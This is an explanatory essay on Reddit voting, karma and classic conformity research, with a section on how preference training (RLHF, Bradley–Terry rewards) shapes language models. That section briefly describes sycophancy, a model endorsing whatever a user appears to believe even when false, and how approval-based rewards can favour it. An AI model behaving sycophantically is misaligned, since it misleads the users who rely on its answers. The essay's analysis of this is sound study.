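# Approval votes, dissent and conformity in people and in preference-trained AI

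## How forum votes and AI ratings work, and what conformity means

Conformity is a shift in what a person says, does or believes towards the position of a group. Psychologists have studied it since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in small groups in a laboratory. Discussion forums and AI development are two newer settings in which group approval is turned into a number. On forums such as Reddit, members vote one another's posts up or down, and the totals affect which posts people see. In AI development, people compare answers from a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind a chatbot), and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. A common worry is that voting teaches forum members to keep unpopular opinions to themselves. There is a similar worry that training on approval makes models agree too readily.

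Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The claim that votes deter dissent is about people who hold a view, expect or receive downvotes, and then say less or say something milder. The claim that ratings teach a model to agree is about training, and it is ambiguous because a model can agree with several parties. It can give the answer that most raters prefer, whoever is asking (rater consensus). It can endorse whatever the particular user seems to believe, even when that is false or ill-judged (sycophancy). Or it can go along with other speakers whose messages appear in the conversation. Evidence of one of these is not evidence of the others. The analogy between forum and model also needs separate evidence, because votes and ratings could both push towards agreement and still work so differently that a remedy for one would do nothing for the other.

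### Votes, scores and karma

Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. Members can stay anonymous. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), which the company prepared before selling shares to the public, describes the basic voting rules. Every post and comment starts with one upvote. Other members can then anonymously vote it up or down, and these votes determine how prominently it appears.

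On Reddit, a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. Each member can vote once per post. A newer post ranks above an older one with the same score, so a post needs an ever-higher score to stay at the top. Comments are scored the same way, and the highest-scoring ones appear first by default. Readers can choose another order, such as "new", or "controversial", which brings up comments with many upvotes and many downvotes.

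Ranking by raw score favours early comments, because they have had the longest time to gather votes and late ones sit where few readers scroll. Reddit introduced a "best" order in October 2009 to correct this, and the forum LessWrong later copied it. The LessWrong announcement, *New “Best” comment sorting system*, compares the method to an opinion poll, with the votes so far as a sample of the vote that would result if every reader took part. The software ranks comments by a cautious estimate of the share of upvotes in that full vote, so that a single upvote does not put a comment at the top. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can therefore outrank one with 40 and 20, although its score is 9 against 20. The method gives a late objection a better chance than it had under raw scores, but it ranks an opinion that splits readers two to one below a blander one that nearly everybody likes,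 even if the divisive comment has won over more people.

Reddit also collapses comments whose scores fall below a threshold, so a reader has to click to see the text. A comment can therefore follow the rules and stay on the site but reach few people. Votes only partly determine the ranking. Reddit's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2024, mentions machine-learning models that recommend posts and order the home feed. Some communities turn off downvotes.

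Votes on a comment also count toward its author's karma, a running total that Reddit displays on the member's profile. The total is approximate because one upvote does not add exactly one point and awards from other members also count, as Android Authority explained in 2022. Members long treated karma as meaningless points, but it took on some financial value in 2024, when Reddit planned to give members with more than 200,000 karma an early chance to buy its shares. *Reddit's biggest risk is its reliance on unpredictable users*, an opinion column in Deccan Herald, described the plan.

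For an ordinary member, karma is more likely to matter for access. Some communities refuse posts from accounts with little karma to guard against spam. Reddit now describes these thresholds as "invisible barriers" to newcomers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, reported that the company wants communities to rely less on thresholds as its automated moderation improves. According to Stuff (2026), karma will become less important over time but won't disappear. Where thresholds remain, a few downvotes can hurt a newcomer more than a longtime member with a lot of karma.

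Few Reddit comments had a negative score when Pew Research Center counted them. Its 2016 report, *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, covered three months of comments and reported that 91% had a positive score, 5% a negative score and 5% a score of zero (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Among comments that named a presidential candidate, 11% counted as downvoted, but the figure was 3% in communities devoted to a single candidate.

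If a comment starts with one upvote, then a comment on which nobody else votes keeps a score of 1 and counts as positive. The 91% therefore means that about one comment in ten lost more votes than it gained from other readers, not that readers approved of the other nine. A low rate of downvoting also doesn't establish that a group is tolerant. Pew Research Center pointed out that moderators can remove critical comments, or ban members, before anyone has a chance to vote. Self-silencing, which is holding a view but not stating it because one expects others to disapprove, would also keep the rate low, because comments that people decide not to write are missing from every count.

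### What counts as dissent

A downvote doesn't show why someone cast it. Pew Research Center lists dislike, irrelevance and breaking the rules of conversation as ordinary reasons for one. According to MakeUseOf, Reddit etiquette is that members shouldn't downvote content just because they disagree with it, which suggests that some do. Anyone studying whether votes deter dissent therefore has to separate dissent from the other things that attract downvotes.

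Dissent is a sincerely held view, allowed by the forum's rules, that most of the speaker's group rejects. For example, on a cycling forum where most members support compulsory helmets, a member dissents by arguing politely, in a thread about helmet laws, that such laws do more harm than good. If the member also calls the others idiots, the downvotes may be for the insult, and if the argument appears under a question about brake pads, they may be for going off topic. A member who makes the argument without believing it, just to start a fight, is trolling. The same polite argument would not be dissent on a forum where most members oppose helmet laws, because whether a view is dissent depends on what the group believes.

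Error is harder to separate from dissent, because the definition of dissent deliberately leaves out whether the dissenter is right. Suppose the member misquotes an injury statistic and readers vote the comment down for that. If the member then posts fewer wrong figures, they have learned to be more accurate, not been deterred from dissenting. The cleanest test of whether votes deter dissent would hold tone, topic and accuracy fixed and vary only whether the group agrees. Observational data from a forum rarely allow that, so a fall in posting after downvotes can have several explanations.

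### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training adjusts a language model that can already write answers towards answers that people, or a model of people, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) set out its standard mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for a large number of prompts. They cannot judge every answer the model might ever give, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model. Its input is a prompt together with an answer, and its output is a single number, the reward. The usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

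P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps fit the raters' choices. If 73% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

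A reward, like a Reddit score, combines many people's judgments into one number and leaves out their reasons. But a reward, unlike a Reddit score, also depends on who is asking and what they have already written, because the prompt is part of the input. This can lead to sycophancy, since the same sentence can get a higher reward in reply to a user who has just asserted it than in reply to a neutral question.

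In the last step the developer tunes the original model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty matters because a reward model is only an imperfect predictor, and a model that chased its scores without restraint could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a compact form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

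The old probability is the chance that the starting model gives a particular answer to a prompt, and the new probability is the chance after tuning. The answer's reward is r. The optimisation pressure, β (beta), is how far training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers and away from its starting behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication, the probabilities of all possible answers must be rescaled to add up to 1. Practical training algorithms only approximate this rule.

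Suppose a model starts out giving answers A and B equally often, and 73% of raters prefer A, so that the gap in reward is 1. With β at 1, the tuned model gives A 73% of the time, the same split as among the raters. With β at 2 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 4, 98%. When β is high, a moderate majority preference can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that more than a quarter of raters favour, even if no rater strongly objects to it.

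The size of the shift also depends on how often the model gave A before training. With the same gap and β at 2, a model that starts by giving A 1% of the time ends up giving it about 7% of the time, while the evenly split model went from 50% to 88%. Shapira and colleagues derive the general result that the shift approaches zero as the starting model becomes certain of either answer. Preference training can therefore change a model's answers most where the model was unsure.

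Developers can apply the same kind of pressure without retraining. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

When a program can check an answer, by running tests on code or verifying a proof, tuning can reward correctness directly instead of approval, and the comparison with forum votes is much weaker. The comparison applies when rewards come from human preferences, because a leaning shared among raters then shows up in the reward. Forum text also reaches language models separately, as training data. Reddit describes its archive as a foundational part of how many leading models were trained, but learning to imitate Reddit comments does not by itself train a model on the votes they received.

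### Going along and being persuaded

Scores and rewards don't show why somebody went along with a group. Much of the vocabulary for discussing that question comes from experiments by the American psychologist Solomon Asch, which he summarised in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch seated a male student in a group of seven to nine people, where all the others were working for the experimenter. Each person looked at a line on one card and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines on a second card was the same length. The student answered last or nearly last. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

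People who judged the lines without pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Facing a unanimous majority, Asch's 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer in about 37% of their judgments. Almost two thirds of their answers were still correct, though popular retellings tend to focus on the conformity. Participants varied widely. Roughly a quarter never gave in, and some went along nearly every time.

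When Asch planted one partner who answered correctly, participants erred only a quarter as often as when they faced the majority alone. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the other dissenter gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's. Much of the majority's power evidently came from its unanimity, and participants did not need anyone to confirm the right answer in order to give it. In another version, the partner joined the majority partway through, and errors immediately rose again.

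Asch interviewed the participants afterwards. Some of those who had yielded had decided that the others must be right and their own eyes wrong. Others had been sure of the correct line but had not wanted to stand out. Psychologists call the first pattern acceptance, which is coming to believe what the group believes, and the second compliance, which is going along in public while privately disagreeing. Spoken answers look the same in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by collecting answers privately. When Asch had participants write their answers while everyone else spoke aloud, errors fell by about two thirds, which suggests that much of the yielding had been compliance.

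A second pair of terms, from Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), describes the motive for conforming. People conform under normative influence to be accepted, and under informational influence because they take others' views as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with participants in separate cubicles, so nobody could tell who had given which answer. Participants made fewer errors than in the face-to-face version but still made some, as one would expect if part of the effect was informational. When the experimenters offered a prize to the most accurate groups, which gave each member a reason not to let the others down, errors about doubled.

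Compliance often goes with normative influence and acceptance with informational influence, but not always. A person who badly wants to belong may come to sincerely believe what the group believes. Forum votes can exert both kinds of influence. If forty strangers vote down a comment about tax law, its author may fear for their standing in the community, or may reasonably suspect that some of the forty know more about tax. Changing one's mind for the second reason can be good judgment, so evidence that people move towards the majority doesn't by itself show that votes suppress honest opinion. Compliance is even harder to tell from acceptance in a language model, because there is no agreed way to establish what it privately believes. Researchers can compare the answer it gives on its own with the answer it gives after reading other people's views, but this measures a change in output, which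 may or may not reflect a change in belief.

Asch's design also required participants to answer when their turn came, so they could only contradict the majority or join it. Members of a forum such as Reddit can say nothing if they expect a hostile reception.

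## Staying silent when in the minority

The best-known theory of why people in the minority keep quiet came out of opinion polling in West Germany. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that an opinion can fade from public life while many people still hold it, because each person who goes quiet gives others a reason to do the same.

The process starts with a fear of isolation, which Noelle-Neumann thought outweighs most people's confidence in their own judgment. People therefore watch those around them to estimate which opinions are common and which are gaining or losing ground. Those who think their side is winning talk freely, while those who think it is losing become unsure and say less. Everyone then hears the confident side more often, and the other side less often, than their actual numbers warrant, so more people on the quieter side stop speaking.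 Eventually, only one of the two opinions is safe to voice. Expectations about the future matter more than present numbers, so a small group that is sure its opinion will gain ground will still speak up.

To measure willingness to speak, Noelle-Neumann asked people to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. Among West Germans surveyed in August 1972 who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of those who welcomed the prospect wanted to discuss it, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger, although the second group was much larger. The gap appeared both among people who followed politics (67% against 43%) and among people who did not (34% against 16%), so a difference in political interest doesn't explain it.

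The pattern did not hold for two of the twelve subjects in the surveys. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, made up only 17% to 25% of the public, but they were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann argued that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" of people who have got used to isolation, or who seek out company and media that agree with them. If she is right, the dissenters who still speak up in a group may not represent everyone who disagrees with it, because the less convinced will have gone quiet first.

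Other researchers disputed both the mechanism and the basic finding. Wolfgang Donsbach, Noelle-Neumann's colleague at Mainz, sympathetically reviewed the objections in *The challenge of the spiral-of-silence theory*. Critics argued that the support of like-minded friends may matter more than the disapproval of strangers, that people may conform because they identify with a group rather than fear it, and that they often misjudge what others think. Donsbach replied that critics tended to overlook the theory's conditions, which limit it to changing opinions that have a moral side and on which the mass media take a recognisable position. But Fuchs et al. (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, tested the central hypothesis with their own survey and rejected it. In their data, readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether people thought the majority agreed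 with them.

It is unclear whether a forum such as Reddit should make a spiral of silence more or less likely. Members can see from the scores roughly what the group thinks, which should make a spiral easier to start. But a member who writes under a pseudonym risks little isolation outside the forum, and can look for a friendlier community on the same site.

### Saying what one does not believe

People can also hide an opinion by stating a different one. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions: a private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, a public preference is what the person conveys to others, and preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

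If a member of a cycling forum that favours compulsory helmets disagrees but skips the thread, they are self-silencing. If they instead write that helmets should be compulsory, they are falsifying their preference, which is a form of compliance.

Pretending to agree with the majority can distort the visible balance of opinion more than staying silent does. Suppose 60 of 100 members favour compulsory helmets and 40 oppose them, but half of the opponents hide their view. If those 20 say nothing, readers see 60 supporters and 20 opponents, or 75% support. If the 20 claim to agree, readers see 80% support.

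Kuran argued that people suffer psychologically when they falsify their preferences, because they resent having to do it. Where people can stay silent without penalty, as they usually can on a forum, one would expect more of them to do so. Kuran also pointed out that hidden opposition can surface very suddenly, since each person who reveals it makes it safer for the next. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

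### A survey of Reddit members

Opinions that people keep to themselves don't appear on a forum, so for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) asked members of political subreddits what they would be willing to post.

The researchers needed subjects that a community allows but that divide its members. Searching existing posts would have missed the ones people avoid, so they gave the language model GPT-4 a community's name, description and rules, and had it propose 20 contentious issues with a statement for each side. Active members then checked that the issues suited the community. The final survey used eleven issues, five generated for the subreddit r/politics and six for r/worldnews, including abortion, voter ID laws, military spending and drone warfare.

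Zhao and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. To show that they knew a subreddit, participants had to identify which two of three post titles came from it. For each issue, they chose the statement they agreed with more, rated how much they agreed with it, and estimated how much most members would. They also said whether members should be able to post it, and the analysis excluded views that a participant thought the community should not allow. A view counted as a minority one if the participant agreed with it and believed that most members disagreed or were neutral. This is close to dissent in the strict sense, except that the study relied on participants' own estimates of whether a view was unpopular.

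Zhao and colleagues collected 439 responses from 58 people about twelve subreddits. Only about a quarter of the responses concerned a perceived minority view. Participants imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet raised their view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it from their main account. The researchers counted any rating above 4 as likely.

By that measure, participants were likely to share 27.9% of the views they thought were in the minority. For majority views, the paper gives 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another. These add up to 100%, so one is probably the percentage that people were not likely to share, but the paper's tables don't show which.

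Zhao and colleagues' main result is that people would have stayed silent in 72.1% of the cases where they held the minority view. That figure overstates self-silencing, because people would also have left roughly half of their majority views unposted, when they had no hostile majority to worry about. Most people on forums don't comment most of the time. The difference between the two rates is a better measure, and it is 19 or 25 percentage points, depending on which figure for majority views is correct.

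The average ratings, which aren't affected by the discrepancy, were 4.15 for majority views and 3.01 for minority ones. The gap was 0.76 points after the analysis controlled for how often people post, how strongly they agreed with the view and several other characteristics. It was 1.21 points under a stricter definition of a minority view, which required the participant's own agreement to differ by more than four points from the agreement they attributed to the majority.

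Willingness to share minority views ranged from 13.3% on one issue to 50% on another, and it also differed between communities. On r/conservative the average rating fell from 3.98 for majority views to 3.10 for minority ones, and on r/politics from 3.15 to 1.68. Some participants belonged to several subreddits, and a few of them would post an opinion where it was popular but not where it was unpopular. These cases are especially informative because only the audience changes. A few participants instead preferred to post where they were outnumbered, but only on r/changemyview, where members invite others to argue with them, and on r/conspiracy.

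Participants were more willing to post minority views in communities where they saw the members as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed a larger share of submissions. Zhao and colleagues had instead expected firm moderation to reassure people by keeping abuse away. They suggest that members often don't know why a post was removed and may take the removal as punishment for an unpopular opinion.

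Both links are uncertain. They are statistically significant when the analysis treats the seven-point ratings as ordinary numbers (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 3% of the time). When it treats the ratings as ordered categories, neither link is significant (p = 0.11 for both), and a third factor, how included members feel, becomes significant instead. The analysis also has only twelve removal rates, one for each subreddit. The lowest was on r/conspiracy (16.0%) and the highest on r/changemyview (41.5%), the two communities where some people preferred to post minority views.

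### Anonymous upvotes and fear of downvotes

The survey also asked whether participants would upvote someone else's comment if it expressed their view. They said they were likely to for 83.0% of majority views but only 65.4% of minority ones. Reddit votes are anonymous, so other members could not have held an upvote against them. People may fear standing out even when nobody can see how they vote. Or they may use upvotes to mark comments they think the community would want to see, and expect that it would not want to see a minority view.

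After the statistical adjustments, the gap was 0.22 points for upvoting and 0.76 for posting. The upvoting gap was not significant (p = 0.07), and Zhao and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. If much of the reluctance to post comes from not wanting to be seen to hold the view, one would expect a smaller gap for upvoting, but posting also takes more effort than voting. Participants were likely to upvote 53.3% of the minority views they would not post. People who stay silent can therefore express dissent by voting, but only once someone else has posted the view.

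None of these results measures how votes or karma affect people's willingness to speak. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the scores participants saw. They mention downvotes as something members may fear, but never asked participants about that fear. They also cite research by Neubaum and Krämer on the sanctions people expect for minority opinions, in which users often gave fear of personal attack as a main reason for not posting. A downvote is much milder than a personal attack, so this is weak evidence that downvotes frighten people. Researchers could test this directly by asking members whether they had held back a particular comment because of the score they expected, or by showing people otherwise identical discussions with different scores and comparing what they write.

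The survey's evidence on self-silencing is also limited because participants reported what they would do in an imagined discussion, which may differ from what they do on Reddit. The comparison is a correlation among 58 people, all in political communities. The survey also can't detect softening, because it counts someone who would post a heavily hedged version of their view as willing to share it.

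Zhao and colleagues compared real posts on r/politics with a survey of its active members. Liberal-leaning news outlets supplied 74.4% of the links they could classify, while 58.6% of the members surveyed described themselves as liberal. A spiral of silence could produce that difference, but so could a small number of very active liberal members. People also don't always withhold unpopular views online. Zhao and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which Chaudhry and Gruzd found that users kept posting racist opinions although these were in the minority, much like Noelle-Neumann's hard core.

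### What newcomers learn from the scores

Votes might deter dissent even on a forum where every voter tolerates it. A newcomer might read a few dozen threads before posting and find that comments that fit the local consensus mostly have high scores, while comments that challenge it mostly have low ones. The newcomer can't see why people voted as they did, and would reasonably conclude that the forum punishes disagreement. A newcomer who disagrees with the consensus would then be sensible to stay quiet or go elsewhere.

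The conclusion could be wrong. The forum's best writers may be long-standing members who share its outlook, while much of the visible disagreement may come from trolls or people who haven't read the earlier discussions. Voters who cared only about quality would then produce the same scores as voters who disliked dissent.

The mistake could also reinforce itself. Thoughtful dissenters are more likely to look around before they post, so the pattern deters them while trolls keep posting. The remaining dissent gets worse on average, its scores fall further, and the next thoughtful newcomer sees stronger evidence of hostility. The membership becomes more uniform, although no existing member has changed their mind or held anything back.

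Defenders of voting can reply that if well-argued criticism also earns high scores, the newcomer learns to back up what they say and loses nothing. This reply works only if voters hold both sides to the same standard. If they demand more evidence from a critic than from someone who repeats what they already believe, the newcomer is partly right, because ordinary dissent scores lower than ordinary agreement even though good dissent does well. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether voters do this.

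Even a fair standard wouldn't remove the deterrent, because the deterrent depends on what newcomers believe about the voters. The survey by Zhao and colleagues can't show whether many newcomers reason this way, because they recruited active members, and the argument concerns people who looked at a forum and never joined in.

### A forum that rewards unpopular opinions

If votes discourage dissent by rewarding agreement, one remedy is to reward dissent instead. The subreddit r/unpopularopinion tried this. Under its 2019 rules, members were supposed to upvote well-written opinions that were unpopular or controversial, and downvote opinions that were popular or badly written. A member could in principle earn karma by saying what most others rejected.

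For *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019) observed the forum for three months, when it had more than 400,000 subscribers, and interviewed seven regular members and three moderators. Some members followed the rule, including one who said he upvoted opinions he disagreed with as long as they were reasonably well written and not hateful. Another didn't know about the rule and usually upvoted what he agreed with. The moderators could not enforce it because they could not see who had voted for what. When a post did well enough to reach Reddit's general front page, people from outside the forum also voted on it, in the ordinary way. Interviewees complained that popular opinions kept rising to the top.

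Whether an opinion is popular also depends on who is asked. In a survey of r/unpopularopinion's members, about 77% were male, 71% were white and 74% were under 25. An opinion can be common among young white men but unpopular in society at large, so members who share it can upvote it and still follow the forum's rule. One interviewee described members as upvoting opinions that they agreed with but believed the rest of the world rejected. Posting such an opinion is not dissent within the forum, even if it would be elsewhere.

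Eom and colleagues concluded that the spiral of silence repeats inside the forum, and that members who realise they are outnumbered there become hesitant to speak. Their evidence is thin, because they spoke to ten volunteers who were all still taking part and did not measure what anyone had withheld. One of the ten, a Chinese student in the United States, had in fact posted that China is not a dystopia at a time when the forum was full of hostile posts about the country.

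The voting rule also has a problem that better enforcement would only partly fix. Some members follow the rule and upvote well-written posts they disagree with, while others ignore it and upvote posts they agree with. A high score therefore mixes disagreement with agreement, so someone with a truly unpopular opinion can't tell from the front page whether the forum would welcome it.

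## What authors do after being voted down

A person whose unpopular opinion is voted down may post less, leave the community, soften their tone, or change the position they express. The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose that on the cycling forum that favours compulsory helmets, a member writes that helmet laws are an idiotic disaster, and the comment scores −12. If their next comment says that helmet laws probably do slightly more harm than good, they have softened their tone but kept their position. If it says that the laws probably do slightly more good than harm, they have also changed their position, at least in public.

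Researchers have used millions of comments to measure how often people post after being voted down, whether they leave, and what tone they use. They have much less evidence about whether people change their positions, although the claim that votes make people conform is mostly about such changes.

### Posting more after a loss

It is hard to tell from forum records what a downvote does to its recipient. People who enjoy controversy attract more downvotes and may also post more, so the two can go together even if neither causes the other. Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram, who study marketing, found a way around this in *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation* (2026). They followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 subreddits, according to Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*

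Their method relies on left-digit bias, the tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. Someone whose karma falls from 101 to 99 is more likely to notice the loss than someone whose karma falls from 102 to 100, because the first digit changes. Luck largely determines which of two similar people ends up just below a round number, so if those who cross it then behave differently, the likely reason is that they noticed the loss.

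People were more likely to post again after the noticeable loss. They also posted more until their karma returned to its old level, which suggests they were trying to repair their reputation. "Downvotes don't silence users," Fong said. The increase is relative to no feedback, according to the abstract, which Lewis (2026) reprinted in *Selling Advice*. Neither the abstract nor Dolan's article gives the size of the increase, and in a sample this large even a small change could be statistically detectable.

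Some subreddits require a minimum amount of karma to post, which could complicate the comparison because moderators may well choose a round number such as 100. A member who fell from 101 to 99 would then also lose the ability to post there, and might post more elsewhere to get it back. That would still be a response to losing karma, but the motive would be more practical than concern for reputation.

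*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) also found that people posted more after a bad reception. The study covered about 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites: CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN, and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. Authors posted about 30% more often after a badly received comment and 20% more often after a well received one. Those who got no feedback posted about 15% less often, so being ignored seems to have discouraged people more than being voted down.

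Cheng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone. They then paired comments with almost the same predicted share, one of which readers had received well and the other badly. The two authors also had to have similar histories. On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs, in which both authors had written about 600 earlier comments on average, with 67% of the votes on them positive. For the analysis of posting frequency, the authors in each pair had also been posting equally often. Because the paired authors were similar before the votes, a difference between them afterwards should be due to the votes.

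A "badly received" comment was one in the bottom quarter of its site by share of upvotes, among comments with at least ten votes. The cut-off was 73% on CNN but 96% on Breitbart, where a comment with 19 upvotes and 1 downvote therefore counted as badly received. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that 95% may feel like a poor result where nearly every comment gets unanimous approval. Still, a commenter with 95% upvotes has not faced a hostile majority, and many of the "punished" authors in the study were probably less unpopular than the word suggests.

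The clearest evidence that downvotes make people post less comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The site used to deduct reputation points from members who downvoted a question, but later stopped. *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) uses this change to isolate the effect of downvotes, since it removed a deterrent to downvoting for reasons unrelated to any particular question. People whose questions received downvotes became less likely to ask or answer again. Those who did return wrote longer posts, which Yang interprets as a sign of greater effort.

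It isn't clear why Stack Overflow and Reddit differ. One possibility is that many people come to Stack Overflow with a single problem and have little reason to stay after a bad reception, while people in the Reddit sample averaged nearly two comments a day and had lost karma to regain. A downvote also means something different on Stack Overflow, where it often marks a question as unclear or badly researched, so Yang's result is about discouragement in general and not about dissent.

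The Reddit result isn't specifically about dissent either. A member who wants their karma back has good reason to post jokes, helpful answers and popular opinions. If the helmet sceptic did that and never mentioned helmets again, they would count as posting more even though they had stopped dissenting. Fong's statement that downvotes don't silence users can therefore be true even if downvotes stop users from voicing some of their opinions.

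### Staying in the community

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram also checked whether people moved to friendlier communities after a noticeable loss, and found no evidence that they did. People kept commenting in the subreddits where they had received the downvotes, and also started commenting in new ones.

On the news sites, people whose comments were badly received were also more likely to stay than people whose comments were well received, and those who got no particular reaction were the most likely to leave. This is weaker evidence than the result on posting frequency, because the researchers could not match people on how likely they were to stay in the first place. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, likewise found that people on a restaurant review platform were more likely to stay after negative feedback than after none.

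The most relevant evidence on whether dissenters leave comes from the debate forum r/changemyview. In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) used a year of comments by about 77,000 people who had taken part there to calculate how likely they were to move between subreddits after high or low scores. Low scores did not drive people out of r/changemyview in the short term, but the effect of sustained low scores was less clear. People who go there expect disagreement, though, and may tolerate more of it than they would elsewhere.

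Efstratiou also cites research on people who left a Reddit community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The scores on their dissenting comments began to fall before they left. The low scores may have helped push them out, or these members may have already stopped believing in the theory, which would explain both the falling scores and their departure.

### Writing worse, or writing defiantly

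Cheng and colleagues' best-known finding is that downvoted authors get worse. They compared each author's next three comments with the one that readers had judged, again using the share of upvotes that the model predicted from the text. The predicted share fell on all four sites after a bad reception and showed no consistent change after a good one. People whose comments were badly received also cast more downvotes in the following week. The simplest theory of learning from reward and punishment predicts nearly the opposite, that punished authors would write better or write less.

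The model is the weak point, because its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual share of upvotes (0.22, where 1 would be perfect). When paid workers labelled 171 comments as good or bad, the predictions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their labels. Two comments with the same predicted rating can therefore differ in ways that readers notice at once, such as a false claim or a sneer.

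This matters because bad comments may come in runs. Someone in a quarrel might write four bad comments in a row, and the model might overrate the first and rate the other three correctly. The author would then seem to have got worse after the downvotes, despite writing badly all along. Cheng and colleagues considered this explanation and noted that the decline was about as large when the later comments were in other threads, whereas quarrels usually stay in one. That is a reasonable answer, but a bad mood or an infuriating news story can affect what a person writes in several threads. The study also can't show whether the decline lasts, because it covers only three later comments per author.

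"Worse" here means rated lower by a model that learned which wording earns upvotes on a particular site, so a low rating partly means that a comment resembles those the site's readers dislike. A commenter who responded to downvotes by arguing the same unpopular view more stubbornly could get a lower rating without writing any less well. Some of the decline may therefore reflect defiance, which would count against the claim that votes produce conformity, since authors who adjusted to their readers should have received higher ratings. Whatever the mix of carelessness and defiance, Cheng and colleagues found no sign that authors' next few comments moved towards what readers wanted.

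Studies of review sites conflict on whether negative feedback improves the quality of reviews. *Any feedback is welcome* found that negative feedback improved both the quality and the frequency of reviews, compared with no feedback. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) found that reviews became fewer but better after a restaurant review platform disabled downvotes. Both results fit the idea that downvotes keep people writing. Neither study is about dissent, because a restaurant review can be unhelpful without being unpopular.

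### What praise teaches

If people adjust to what a group likes, they may learn more from upvotes than from downvotes. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, studied 11 million Reddit posts over four months. They matched people who had received many upvotes or "gold" (an award that other members paid for) on a post with people who had written similar posts in the same communities without that success. They compared how each group's behaviour changed.

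The praised members posted 2% more per day than the matched group. Their later posts scored 57% higher, and moderators removed 2% fewer of them per day. The increase in posting and the drop in removals after a highly upvoted post were larger for newcomers than for established members.

Lambert and colleagues treat higher scores as a sign of higher quality, and they may be right. A newcomer whose careful answer scores well has learned what a good answer looks like, and the fall in removals suggests that people also got better at following the rules. But scores would also rise if people had learned which opinions the community likes. On the cycling forum, a newcomer with mixed feelings about helmets might see a pro-helmet comment score very well and from then on post only their favourable thoughts about helmets, without saying anything false or being voted down.

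Readers can also start treating an author differently when the writing hasn't changed. Cheng and colleagues found that after a badly received comment on CNN, the author's later comments in the same thread got an upvote share 48 percentage points lower than their wording predicted. Some of that gap may come from weaknesses in the prediction model, but readers may also have turned against the author. On Reddit, recognition might instead raise a praised member's later scores. Cheng and colleagues judged the text alone and found no consistent improvement after praise, so readers' recognition of the author could explain at least part of the 57%.

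### Softer tone and changed position

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram needed a different comparison to study tone. They compared comments whose scores had fallen from positive to negative with other comments by the same person whose scores had fallen without changing sign. They used a Google language tool to identify the topics in each comment and rate the intensity of the wording. When the score of an intensely worded comment went negative, its author tended to write less intensely the next time they mentioned that topic. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that upvotes had no equivalent effect.

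Part of this might have happened without any votes, because people tend to be calmer after writing something unusually heated. Comparing comments by the same person solves this problem only if the comments that ended up with negative scores were no more heated than the others. The result also excludes people who dropped the topic, since they have no later comment to rate. They may have reacted more strongly than those who toned down their comments.

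Either of the helmet sceptic's two later comments would count as a fall in intensity. "Slightly more harm than good" and "slightly more good than harm" are both much milder than "idiotic disaster", and a tool that rates intensity would probably give them similar scores. The study therefore shows that people softened their wording, but not whether they kept their positions.

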